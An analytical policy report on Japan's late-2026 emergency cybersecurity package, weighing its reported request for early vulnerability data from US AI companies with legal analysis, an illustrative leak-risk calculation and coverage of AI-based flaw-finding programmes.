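On 26 October Takaichi held the first meeting of a nine-minister group on cybersecurity, which included the ministers responsible for finance, industry, telecoms, defence and the police. She told them to prepare an emergency package by the end of the following week and to consider what funding it would need. Her instructions covered four areas, according to 春夏冬.

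The first was help for victims. Takaichi wanted companies to get support wherever they first asked for it, and told IPA and the police to expand their advice services. The NCO was to develop a way to bring in private experts from the initial response through recovery. Demand for help had already been growing. IPA's cybersecurity advice desk handled 309 consultations from July to September 2026, up from 162 in the same quarter a year earlier.

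Takaichi also told each minister to collect information quickly from breached companies in the industries they oversee, whether or not the companies count as critical infrastructure, and to pass it to the NCO. This would cover many companies that the October reporting duty leaves out. However, those companies have no equivalent legal duty to give the NCO technical details, and a company that has just lost millions of customers' records has reasons to withhold embarrassing details. The government also planned to bring more security companies into a council that shares information between the public and private sectors. This could help because a security company often investigates several victims and may recognise the same attack.

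Takaichi said that once the government had established the facts of an attack, it would choose from all its options, including disabling the attackers' servers. She asked for cooperation with allies to identify those responsible.

The last area was finding weaknesses before attackers do. Takaichi told Akazawa to speed up two IPA projects. In one, top specialists would use powerful AI to simulate attacks and get the flaws they found fixed. The other would set up a network to observe attacks across supply chains, including small companies. She also told ministers to bring forward AI-based checks of the government's own systems, drawing on the Japan AI Safety Institute's expertise.

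Takaichi did not mention the response headquarters that the LDP had put at the centre of its proposal. She gave no figures for the expanded services or completion dates for the projects, and it was not yet clear whether the money would come from existing budgets. The instructions covered the use of AI in Japan's own searches for flaws but did not include a request for those that American AI companies had already found.

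## Early November 2026: what Japan wants from the companies, and what it could prevent

Early on Thursday 5 November, the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press reported that Japan wanted US technology companies to share information about software flaws that were not yet public. It gave rising risk as the reason and expected ministers to meet as early as the next day to announce an emergency plan. iTnews reported that Japan was seeking early access to vulnerability data from US AI companies.

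Cailian Press cited no source and named no official, ministry or company. It also did not report how many days' notice Japan wants or who in Japan would receive the data. Prime Minister Takaichi's public instructions do not provide these details. On 6 November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, she ordered a study of changes to the 2025 cyber law so that the government could learn more about attacks aimed at Japan. Neither that order nor her instructions of 26 October mentioned flaws that AI companies have found but nobody has used yet. The National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) would be the natural body to make the request, since Takaichi wants ministries to send it what they learn from breached companies, but that is a guess.

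It matters whether Japan is asking "technology companies" or "AI companies". Anthropic mostly finds flaws in other people's software, so it knows where a flaw is but often not when the patch will come. Microsoft maintains its own software, so it knows when the patch will come and can supply a workaround. Google both finds flaws in other people's software and maintains its own. If Japan mainly wants engineers to be ready on the day a patch comes out, Microsoft may be more useful to it than Anthropic.

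"Early" is vague too. The companies could notify Japan when a model first flags a possible flaw, when the maintainer confirms it, or when the patch is nearly finished. In the first case, most of the information would be unchecked. In the last, Japan would have only a few days, but it could plan around them.

The request fits a plan from May, when ministries adopted a package called Project YATA-Shield ("Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI"). *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, a set of slides from the health ministry, lists closer cooperation with foreign governments and large technology companies as the first measure for finding and fixing flaws. That could cover almost anything from model access to joint exercises, while a request for unpublished flaws is much more specific.

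### Why Japan can only ask

Japanese law probably gives the government no power to demand this data. The reporting duty in the 2025 law on active cyber defence covers cyberattacks, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. A flaw that an AI model finds in a software library during a test is not a cyberattack.

The provision closest to the request is Article 42, which deals with suppliers of computers and software. It apparently lets the government tell a supplier what it knows about a flaw in the supplier's product and ask for material. The supplier only has to make an effort to comply, a kind of duty that is common in Japanese law and normally carries no penalty.

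If that is how the article works, it fits an AI company badly. If Anthropic found a flaw in a Taiwanese manufacturer's router, the manufacturer would be the supplier. The government could ask the manufacturer about the flaw, but Article 42 would give it no particular claim on Anthropic. Google would be the supplier if the flaw were in its own Chrome browser, but even then a Japanese ministry could do little if the California company declined to help. The article also seems designed for the opposite situation, in which the government knows about a flaw and needs the maker to fix it.

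A stronger Japanese law might backfire. If it imposed a duty modelled on China's, Japanese security companies could drop to the lowest tier of Microsoft's early-warning programme, where they would get only six hours' notice. A voluntary arrangement avoids this problem and lets the AI companies attach conditions, such as a ban on passing the data to other agencies.

### What early notice could save: an invented example

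The numbers in this example are invented. A program runs on 100,000 machines worldwide, 4,000 of them in Japan. Someone reports a flaw in it to the maintainer on day 0, and the maintainer publishes a patch on day 60. Attackers can use the flaw from that day, because they can work it out from the patch. Japanese operators normally install the patch on day 75, after 15 days of preparation.

Now suppose the Japanese government hears about the flaw on day 50 and tells the operators, who do the preparation in advance and install the patch the day it comes out. Each of the 4,000 machines avoids 15 days of exposure, for a total of 60,000 machine-days.

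The cost comes from a possible leak. If the details reach attackers on day 50, all 100,000 machines are exposed for ten extra days, during which no patch exists. That is 1,000,000 machine-days. The gain equals the expected loss when the probability of a leak is

0.04 × 15 / 10 = 0.06, or 6%.

Below 6%, telling Japan early reduces the world's total exposure. Above it, the total goes up.

Nobody has published a leak rate for programmes of this kind. Suspected leaks from Microsoft's programme became public in 2012, 2021 and 2025. Microsoft released monthly patches about 160 times in that period, so a very rough estimate is that roughly 2% of releases had a publicly suspected leak. The true rate could be higher, since leaks are hard to notice, or lower, since some of the suspicions may have been wrong.

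Japan gets all of the gain from the arrangement, while operators in other countries bear most of the risk. At a leak probability of 6%, the expected loss is 60,000 machine-days, of which Japan bears 2,400 and everyone else 57,600. Japan would come out ahead even if a leak were certain, because it would save 60,000 machine-days and lose 40,000. Japan's view of acceptable risk is therefore a poor guide for a company with customers everywhere, which should want a much lower leak probability than Japan would accept.

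The result also depends on what the notice contains. Suppose it includes a workaround, and Japanese operators apply it on day 50. Their machines are then protected until they install the patch, even if that takes until day 75 as usual. A leak would therefore expose only the other 96,000 machines. The break-even probability hardly changes, but none of the harm from a leak now falls on Japan.

A more limited notice would give only the product's name and the date of the patch. Operators could still list their machines and book the downtime, but they could not test as much, so suppose they install the patch on day 65 and save ten days. If this notice leaks, attackers would have to find the flaw themselves, so suppose leaks add two days of exposure on average instead of ten.

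| Notice to Japan on day 50 | Machine-days Japan saves | Machine-days a leak adds worldwide | Break-even leak probability | Net gain worldwide at a 3% leak probability | Net gain for Japan at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 60,000 | 1,000,000 | 6% | 30,000 | 58,800 |
| Full details and a workaround | 60,000 | 960,000 | 6.25% | 31,200 | 60,000 |
| Product name and patch date | 40,000 | 200,000 | 20% | 34,000 | 39,760 |

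At 3%, the limited notice is best for the world as a whole, but Japan does better with full details. If a company asked Japan which of the three it wanted, Japan would have good reason to choose the one with the workaround, even though the company would have good reason to offer the limited one.

Several of the assumptions could be badly wrong. The example treats every day of exposure as equally dangerous, but a leak to one spy agency probably endangers fewer machines than a public patch that any criminal can study. If a day of exposure after a leak is a third as dangerous as a day after a public patch, the break-even probability for full details rises to 18%.

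Attackers may also have the flaw already. IT之家 reports that Anthropic based its old 90-day deadline on the assumptions that flaws could stay private for a fairly long time and that two researchers rarely found the same one. Anthropic no longer relies on those assumptions. If there is a 50% chance that attackers have the flaw by day 50, a leak adds half as much harm on average, and the break-even probability doubles to 12%. A workaround also becomes more valuable, because it protects Japan on days when nobody else has any defence.

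But sharing reports early slows down patches, according to Google's Project Zero. If attackers are already using the flaw, a one-day delay in the patch adds 100,000 machine-days of exposure worldwide, which is more than Japan avoids by saving 15 days.

The example also works if the patch takes less than 60 days. From January, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws after 30 days, so notice on day 50 would often come too late. But if a patch comes out on day 30, notice on day 20 gives Japan the same ten days to prepare.

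### Would operators use the extra days?

The European Commission argues for early notice of exploited flaws because defenders need time to protect themselves. But Cary and Del Rosso advised the United States against copying China's database, partly because patches took only nine days on average. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no patch, so on this point the argument for early notice is stronger now than when Cary and Del Rosso wrote.

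A bigger weakness is the assumption that operators will act on the notice. In the example, they install the patch on the day it comes out. If they take until day 70, they save five days instead of 15, and the break-even leak probability falls to 2%. An operator that normally needs 15 days may be slow because it has too few engineers or no list of its machines, and a government warning won't fix either problem in a week. Operators that patch quickly could easily act on the notice, but they have less to gain, since one that normally takes three days can save at most three.

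In the joint alert of 18 May, the government had already asked infrastructure operators to prepare for more and faster patches, with top managers leading the work. Companies that followed this advice can make good use of early notice, and those that haven't should probably follow it first.

Early notice also doesn't help with old flaws. In *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身*, the Japanese engineer Jxck (2026) observes that many of the actual attacks involved predictable design mistakes and software that nobody had updated, and doesn't think most of the attacks needed AI. Early notice would be most useful against flaws like those in PHP, where the software is widely used and the fix reaches everyone at once.

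### Equal treatment of allies

Finance Minister Katayama called in June for most-favoured treatment on information about a suspended model, and the same reasoning applies to software flaws. Japanese banks and power companies run much of the same software as American ones. If a US agency learns about a flaw a month before the public, only American operators can prepare in that time.

The US government does hear about some flaws first. In June, Anthropic promised to take part in several US agencies' shared clearinghouse for software flaws. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some cryptography while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government, according to ITmedia NEWS's *AnthropicとOpenAIが共同声明* (2026). The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new US standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers,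 and they now plan to switch to such encryption earlier, in the first half of 2027. Encryption takes years to replace, so a few months' warning is very useful to any government, and Japanese officials could fairly ask when they would have been told.

The companies treat the US government differently because they are American and it can regulate them. That doesn't make Japanese operators any safer, but it does suggest that Japan needs to talk to Washington as well as to the companies. Britain's experience suggests the same. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* describes how Britain's AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep its early access to new US models, after reports that the White House had restricted it. That access is for safety testing and does not include flaws found in other people's software. Still, if Washington can influence who tests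 a model, it can probably influence who hears about the model's most sensitive findings.

Another reply is that a company which tells Japan will have to tell South Korea, Australia, Germany and many others. That is not clearly a reason to refuse them all. Suppose ten countries get the full details in the invented example, each with 4% of the machines and an independent 6% chance of leaking. Together they save 600,000 machine-days. The chance of at least one leak is about 46%, and further leaks add no significant harm, so the expected loss is about 460,000 machine-days. The saving exceeds the expected loss, whereas telling Japan alone, with the same 6% chance of a leak, only broke even.

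This harms the countries left out, which hold 60% of the machines in the example and face a leak almost half the time. Treating allies equally is fair among the allies, but to Brazil or Indonesia it would look much like the present arrangement with more countries included.

### Leaks

Project Zero's refusal to share reports early and the 2023 letter against the EU's reporting duty both rest partly on the fear of leaks. That objection applies more strongly to Japan's request than to the final EU law, which covers only flaws that attackers are already using. Japan apparently wants information about flaws in general, including those that only a finder and a maintainer know about.

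The breach of the Government Solution Service will worry a cautious company. If it applied the EU's rule for national teams that have suffered a breach, it would want to see the results of the Digital Agency's review before sending anything to a system connected with the ministries.

The data would be safer if it were kept off such systems and shown to very few people. JPCERT/CC already handles secret reports, and OpenAI's policy allows the company to share information with bodies of this kind. But this secrecy conflicts with the purpose of the request, because telling officials about a flaw protects nobody until they tell the operators. If each of the 258 infrastructure operators then told a few engineers, about a thousand people would know. JPCERT/CC could instead keep the details and give the operators only a product name, a date and perhaps a workaround. This would provide most of the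 benefit in the example at much lower risk, though a workaround can reveal where the flaw is.

If one notice leaks, others probably will also leak, because an intruder who reads the mailbox where the notices arrive learns of every flaw that is still secret. This does not change the average loss per flaw, but a country might have to deal with 50 unpatched flaws in the same week.

### Could Japan keep a flaw for its own use?

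The signatories of the 2023 letter worried that agencies might use reported flaws for spying or attacks, and Japan's law gives some reason for the same worry. According to JST, it lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces shut down harmful servers. To do that they need a way into the server, such as an unpublished flaw in its software. In October the ruling party asked for more of this capacity in the defence ministry. There is no evidence that Japan wants the AI companies' data for this purpose, but a company would be right to ask whether it does.

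Japan could do less harm with early access than a government that finds a flaw itself. When an intelligence agency is the only one that knows about a flaw, it can keep the flaw unpatched by not reporting it. If Anthropic has already reported the flaw, the maintainer can patch it whatever Japan does, so Japan could use it for only a few weeks or months.

This reply fails for flaws that the maintainer has not heard about, and Anthropic's queue contains an unknown number of them. If Japan learned of these first, it would know about flaws that the maintainer could not yet fix. A sensible arrangement would therefore exclude any flaw that the company has not yet reported to the maintainer. It could also copy Microsoft's contracts, which forbid partners from taking part in attacks, but compliance with such a ban is hard to check from outside, so the exclusion is probably more useful.

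### Thousands of reports that nobody has checked

Japan would gain little from receiving all of Anthropic's unreviewed candidates, since a flood of AI-found flaws could overwhelm IPA and JPCERT/CC, as the JNSA speaker warned in July. Confirmed flaws would be easier to handle, but there are still many of them. Between late May and early November, maintainers patched about 530 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or roughly three a day. Operators given early notice of each one would soon stop reading the warnings, which would arrive at that rate from Anthropic alone and cover programs in 680 open-source projects, many of which no Japanese power company has ever installed.

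Neither Anthropic nor the Japanese government can decide alone which flaws matter most to Japan. Anthropic knows how serious a flaw is but not which Japanese hospitals run the affected program. The company could send product names to JPCERT/CC, which would ask for more only when a product matters in Japan. This would be safer than having the government send Anthropic a list of its most important software, because that list would be valuable to an attacker. The models that Japan can already use would help check reported flaws by reproducing them on a test machine, but people would still have to judge the results.

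A manufacturer may be better placed than a ministry to choose which factories and power plants to warn. *Anthropic、AIで発見したOSSの脆弱性を保守担当者へ迅速通知* (三村, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic announced a programme with 11 companies, including Hitachi, to defend critical infrastructure. The programme deals with the security of computers that run physical equipment. Hitachi makes industrial control systems, so it can find out which customers have an affected part and when each can stop a machine to replace the software. A warning sent through Hitachi could reach the right plant without going through a government database, but it would not help plants that bought their controls from another company.

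## 6 November to early December 2026: what was adopted and what companies offered

The emergency package that Japan's ministers adopted on 6 November apparently does not mention unpublished software flaws known to AI companies. Its closest measure is a new team of security experts at IPA. According to ABC News, the team is to cooperate with technology companies and with advanced AI developers in friendly countries "to keep Japan's security expertise up to date". The industry ministry was to set up the team by the end of November, but the cooperation has no known deadline.

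This is much weaker than the request iTnews reported. Keeping expertise up to date could mean a training course, an early look at a new model or a list of flaws.

Jxck summarised all four parts of the package and quoted the passage on the IPA team, but listed no measure on early vulnerability data. Jxck could have missed a short clause, and the government can ask a company for data without putting the request in a public plan. The request may also fall under Project YATA-Shield, the May package that already called for closer cooperation with large technology companies. So officials may well still want the data, but apparently no ministry has publicly taken responsibility for getting it.

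### The government's admission about basic security

The government acknowledged in the package that basic security measures were inadequate in many of the recent breaches, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026). This weakens the case for early notice as a response to the breaches, but it doesn't show how the attackers got in, since a company with poor basic security can also be breached through a zero-day vulnerability.

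The first part of the package deals with these basics. Jxck notes that its title refers to basic measures that "also" use AI, and reads this as a message that everyone should do the ordinary things properly. One of them is to delete personal data that a company no longer needs, which limits the damage from any break-in, whichever flaw the attackers use. For example, when attackers got into Studio's website-building service, the Digital Agency's form entries there were all more than three years old. The privacy regulator aims to revise its security guidelines in January.

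### What the 10 billion yen pays for

On the same day, the cabinet released about 10 billion yen ($63 million) from this year's reserve funds. 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026) gives the exact amounts from official budget documents:

| Recipient | Million yen | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Police Agency | 4,115.9 | Cybersecurity equipment and related costs |
| Digital Agency | 3,799.5 | Security of the agency's systems |
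| Cabinet Secretariat | 2,043.7 | AI-based checks for flaws in important government systems |
| Total | 9,959.1 | |

This money covers only what the government considered immediately necessary. Prime Minister Takaichi asked the finance minister and others to keep working on funding for the whole package, and the government has not given a total.

About nine-tenths of the Digital Agency's share, or roughly a third of the reserve money, is for the Government Solution Service, the ministries' shared IT system that attackers entered through a VPN device. An AI company deciding whether to trust the Japanese government with undisclosed software flaws would welcome this spending, but would also want to know whether the repairs had worked.

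The police will spend most of their share on licences, equipment and computers, and about 5% on training and similar costs. The Cabinet Secretariat listed its 2 billion yen under licence fees and similar items. Much of that probably pays for AI tools. Japan is thus paying to search its own systems for flaws, which doesn't require a list of flaws from anyone else.

The industry ministry is not among the three recipients. The IPA team presumably has to use existing money or wait for later funding.

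### The IPA team

Industry Minister Ryosei Akazawa explained the idea behind the team on 23 October, arguing that defenders have to cover everything and prepare for the attacks they expect, while an attacker needs to find only one hole and looks for something unexpected. Akazawa therefore wanted "top gun" specialists who could attack a system better than real attackers and find its weaknesses first. 日本時事新聞 reported these remarks in *経産相、IPAにホワイトハッカーチームを11月中に設置へ AIで模擬攻撃し弱点探す* (2026).

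At the same news conference, a reporter pointed out that OpenAI and a Google-owned security company had used advanced AI to find long-overlooked flaws. Akazawa mentioned the planned team again in his answer. He apparently saw the American discoveries as a reason for Japan to search for flaws itself. Reports that Japan also wanted other people's results came at least two weeks later.

Under the text that Jxck quotes, IPA will provide an environment for using powerful AI, and the team will carry out penetration tests. It will also train security companies to run such tests, give them AI-based environments to practise in, and develop tools for them. Training these companies partly addresses the concern that one team can examine only a few companies. If the team trains 50 firms and each tests 20 customers a year, 1,000 companies would be tested each year. But those firms need staff available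 for training, and the customers still have to fix the problems that the testers find.

Early vulnerability data could help such a team. If Anthropic told it that a certain file-transfer program had an unpublished flaw, the testers could check whether a client used that program and whether an attacker could reach it from the internet. Without the data, they might miss the flaw. However, testers who had the data could hardly explain the finding to the client without revealing part of the secret.

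The testers would also have to be trustworthy, since they break into real systems with the owner's consent. Akazawa promised to take care over this but did not explain how. Trust would matter even more if the same people received information about flaws that affect companies worldwide.

A company that fears Japan might use its data to break into servers would have less reason to worry about IPA than about the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO). On 27 October Akazawa told reporters that the IPA team was not meant for active cyber defence. The law assigns that work to the police, the defence ministry and the Cabinet Secretariat, which includes the NCO. IPA could still pass the information on, so the company would need an agreement that forbids this.

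It is unclear whether the team started on time. IPA had announced nothing by 1 November, and on 19 November Jxck still described the launch as a plan. By late October the ministry had not given the team's size, budget or the industries it would test first.

### AI checks of government systems

The package also brings forward AI-based checks of government systems, though Jxck was unsure whether the IPA team would take part. The Japan AI Safety Institute also has a role, which Jxck reads as a response to people who object to leaving security to AI. A scanner that behaves unpredictably inside a ministry's network could itself do harm, so someone has to assess it first.

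Local governments will get help from a support team that works with specialist companies, according to ITmedia NEWS's *サイバー攻撃への緊急対策、「トップガン人材」チーム設立へ 予備費100億円支出* (2026). Jxck adds that the communications ministry is in charge of this work. A small town could have an AI model examine its systems without hiring anyone who knows how to run the model.

These checks can uncover flaws in software that a ministry or town commissioned for itself, which an American company would probably never have examined. They are less efficient for common software, because if 500 towns use the same web server, each would pay for a search that Anthropic has already done. Early notice would save some of that effort, though a town would still have to check its own settings and find out which version it runs.

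### Getting information in and passing warnings on

The second part of the package deals with collecting information. The government will urge security companies with a lot of data on attacks to join its public-private information-sharing council. Jxck's summary also includes cloud providers. The NCO leads this work, while IPA and NICT, a research institute under the communications ministry, cooperate on analysis.

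Google and Microsoft both sell cloud services and maintain widely used software, so the council could give Japan closer contact with two companies that know of unpublished flaws. TrendAI, which runs the Zero Day Initiative, would also be an obvious candidate for membership. But a company's membership would not automatically entitle the government to details of those flaws. A security company that gets early details from Microsoft has signed a non-disclosure agreement, so it could not simply repeat them at a council meeting.

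The council's purpose also seems different. *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists stronger threat intelligence among the package's main features. Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods, such as the address of a server they use. It helps a company recognise an attack already under way somewhere. It would not normally include a flaw that an AI model has recently found and no attacker has exploited.

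The government also needs a way to pass warnings on. It planned to set up an outreach team in November to advise organisations that attackers seem likely to target. The team could, for example, tell a hospital to restrict access to a particular program without explaining why. A separate public-private rescue squad will help after an attack, but its secretariat is not due until the end of March 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Emergency Package to Feature Cyber Rescue Squad* (2026).

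Japan can already warn many companies quickly about published flaws. On 22 October, the day after the PHP fixes came out, the industry ministry sent a warning through about 1,000 industry associations and other bodies, 日本時事新聞 reports. Three organisations under the ministry had their websites down for maintenance around that time. An unpublished flaw could not be shared that widely and stay secret.

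So far, the PHP case has also caused no known damage in Japan that a few days' early notice would have prevented. The US agency CISA listed both flaws as exploited on 26 October, but IPA knew of no attacks on Japanese victims as of 27 October. The public warning may have come soon enough, or victims may not have noticed the attacks yet.

The package includes closer relations with allies and like-minded countries, through meetings and joint exercises that could lead to joint investigations. These personal contacts may help Japan get early notice more than the wording suggests, because a company or foreign agency is more likely to share a secret with officials it knows. But the stated aim is to deal with attacks.

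### Possible changes to the law

On 6 November Takaichi also told the minister responsible for cybersecurity to consider revising the 2025 cyber law. She wants critical infrastructure operators to report attacks to the government within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. The current rules require a first report "promptly" but set no deadline in hours.

日本時事新聞 argues that the government should put a numerical deadline in the rules, since companies may otherwise interpret "promptly" differently. The first report only has to contain what the company already knows, so a short deadline would not force it to finish its investigation. That seems right, though an operator in the middle of an attack may resent any extra paperwork.

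Faster reports could also give Japan something to offer in exchange for early notice. If Japan noticed an attack on an unpatched flaw and told Anthropic the same day, the company could hold the maintainer to its seven-day deadline for such cases.

Takaichi asked for another study on whether the NCO should be able to detect and analyse suspicious traffic to private companies as well as government bodies. She wants the study to look at how other major countries do this. The 2025 law's rules on communications data are not yet in force, and a review was due about three years after they take effect. Takaichi is therefore considering changes before the government has any experience with those rules.

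Japan could learn about some zero-days through such monitoring, without help from an AI company. If the NCO could see attack traffic to Japanese companies, as Cloudflare did for its own customers before the PHP fixes, it might notice an attack on an unpublished flaw and suggest a filter. But it would learn nothing about flaws that nobody had exploited yet, which an AI company's data could reveal.

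The Japanese constitution protects the secrecy of communications. ITmedia NEWS raises this as a problem for another measure in the package, which would have telecoms companies block websites that carry stolen data. Monitoring traffic to private companies would presumably raise similar questions, so Japan may not get this source of information soon. Neither change would give Japan the power to make a company in California disclose flaws.

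### What the companies offered

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber became news in Japan on the morning the ministers met. It is a security version of GPT-6 Astra that is much better at finding flaws and writing attack code. OpenAI limits it to defenders who pass strict vetting, and wants them to protect critical infrastructure before attacks with advanced AI become common, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、サイバーセキュリティ特化型「GPT-6 Cyber」発表 Firefoxの未知の脆弱性81件を発見* (2026).

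GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser. A Japanese agency that passed the vetting could search Firefox with the same model and would probably find some of the same flaws. It would receive OpenAI's list only if the company chose to share it.

In November Google offered early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber and to CodeMender, the repair tool that Japan's three largest banks have been able to use since June. "Early access" here means using a tool before other customers can, but it does not include the flaws Google has already found.

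Model access may still be the better offer for some organisations. A bank with its own security engineers can use a model to examine its payment software, which no American company will have searched. A small hospital where nobody can operate such a model would benefit more from being told which program to update.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the US government do not appear to have answered Japan's request publicly. This is only weak evidence that they refused, because an arrangement to share undisclosed flaws would probably be confidential, and OpenAI could start one under its existing policy without announcing it.

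### The December dispute over cryptography

In early December, the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported to the US government led to a dispute. The National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

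The companies responded on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The US government heard about the weaknesses before the public did. It is not known whether the government or the companies told Japan or any other ally in advance. If the weaknesses really pose no immediate threat, any delay has probably not harmed Japan so far, though Japan may have lost time for planning new encryption.

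Coordinated disclosure also works less well for weaknesses in encryption methods. When a model finds a flaw in Firefox, one maintainer can write a patch and send it to everyone. But an encryption method may be built into thousands of products from different companies, all of which may have to change. A leaked weakness would therefore stay useful to attackers for much longer and could do far more harm. This is a good reason for the companies to restrict access, and to refuse Japan's request if Japan asked for these findings.

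The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems. It may want a small team so that attackers learn nothing, so that it can use the weaknesses itself, or both, and the reported request does not show which. An ally that depends on the same encryption cannot be sure that the agency would want it told early.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If other countries' models will soon find the same weaknesses, withholding them from Japan protects the secret only briefly and leaves Japan less time to prepare, but telling fewer governments looks much wiser if nobody else finds them for years.
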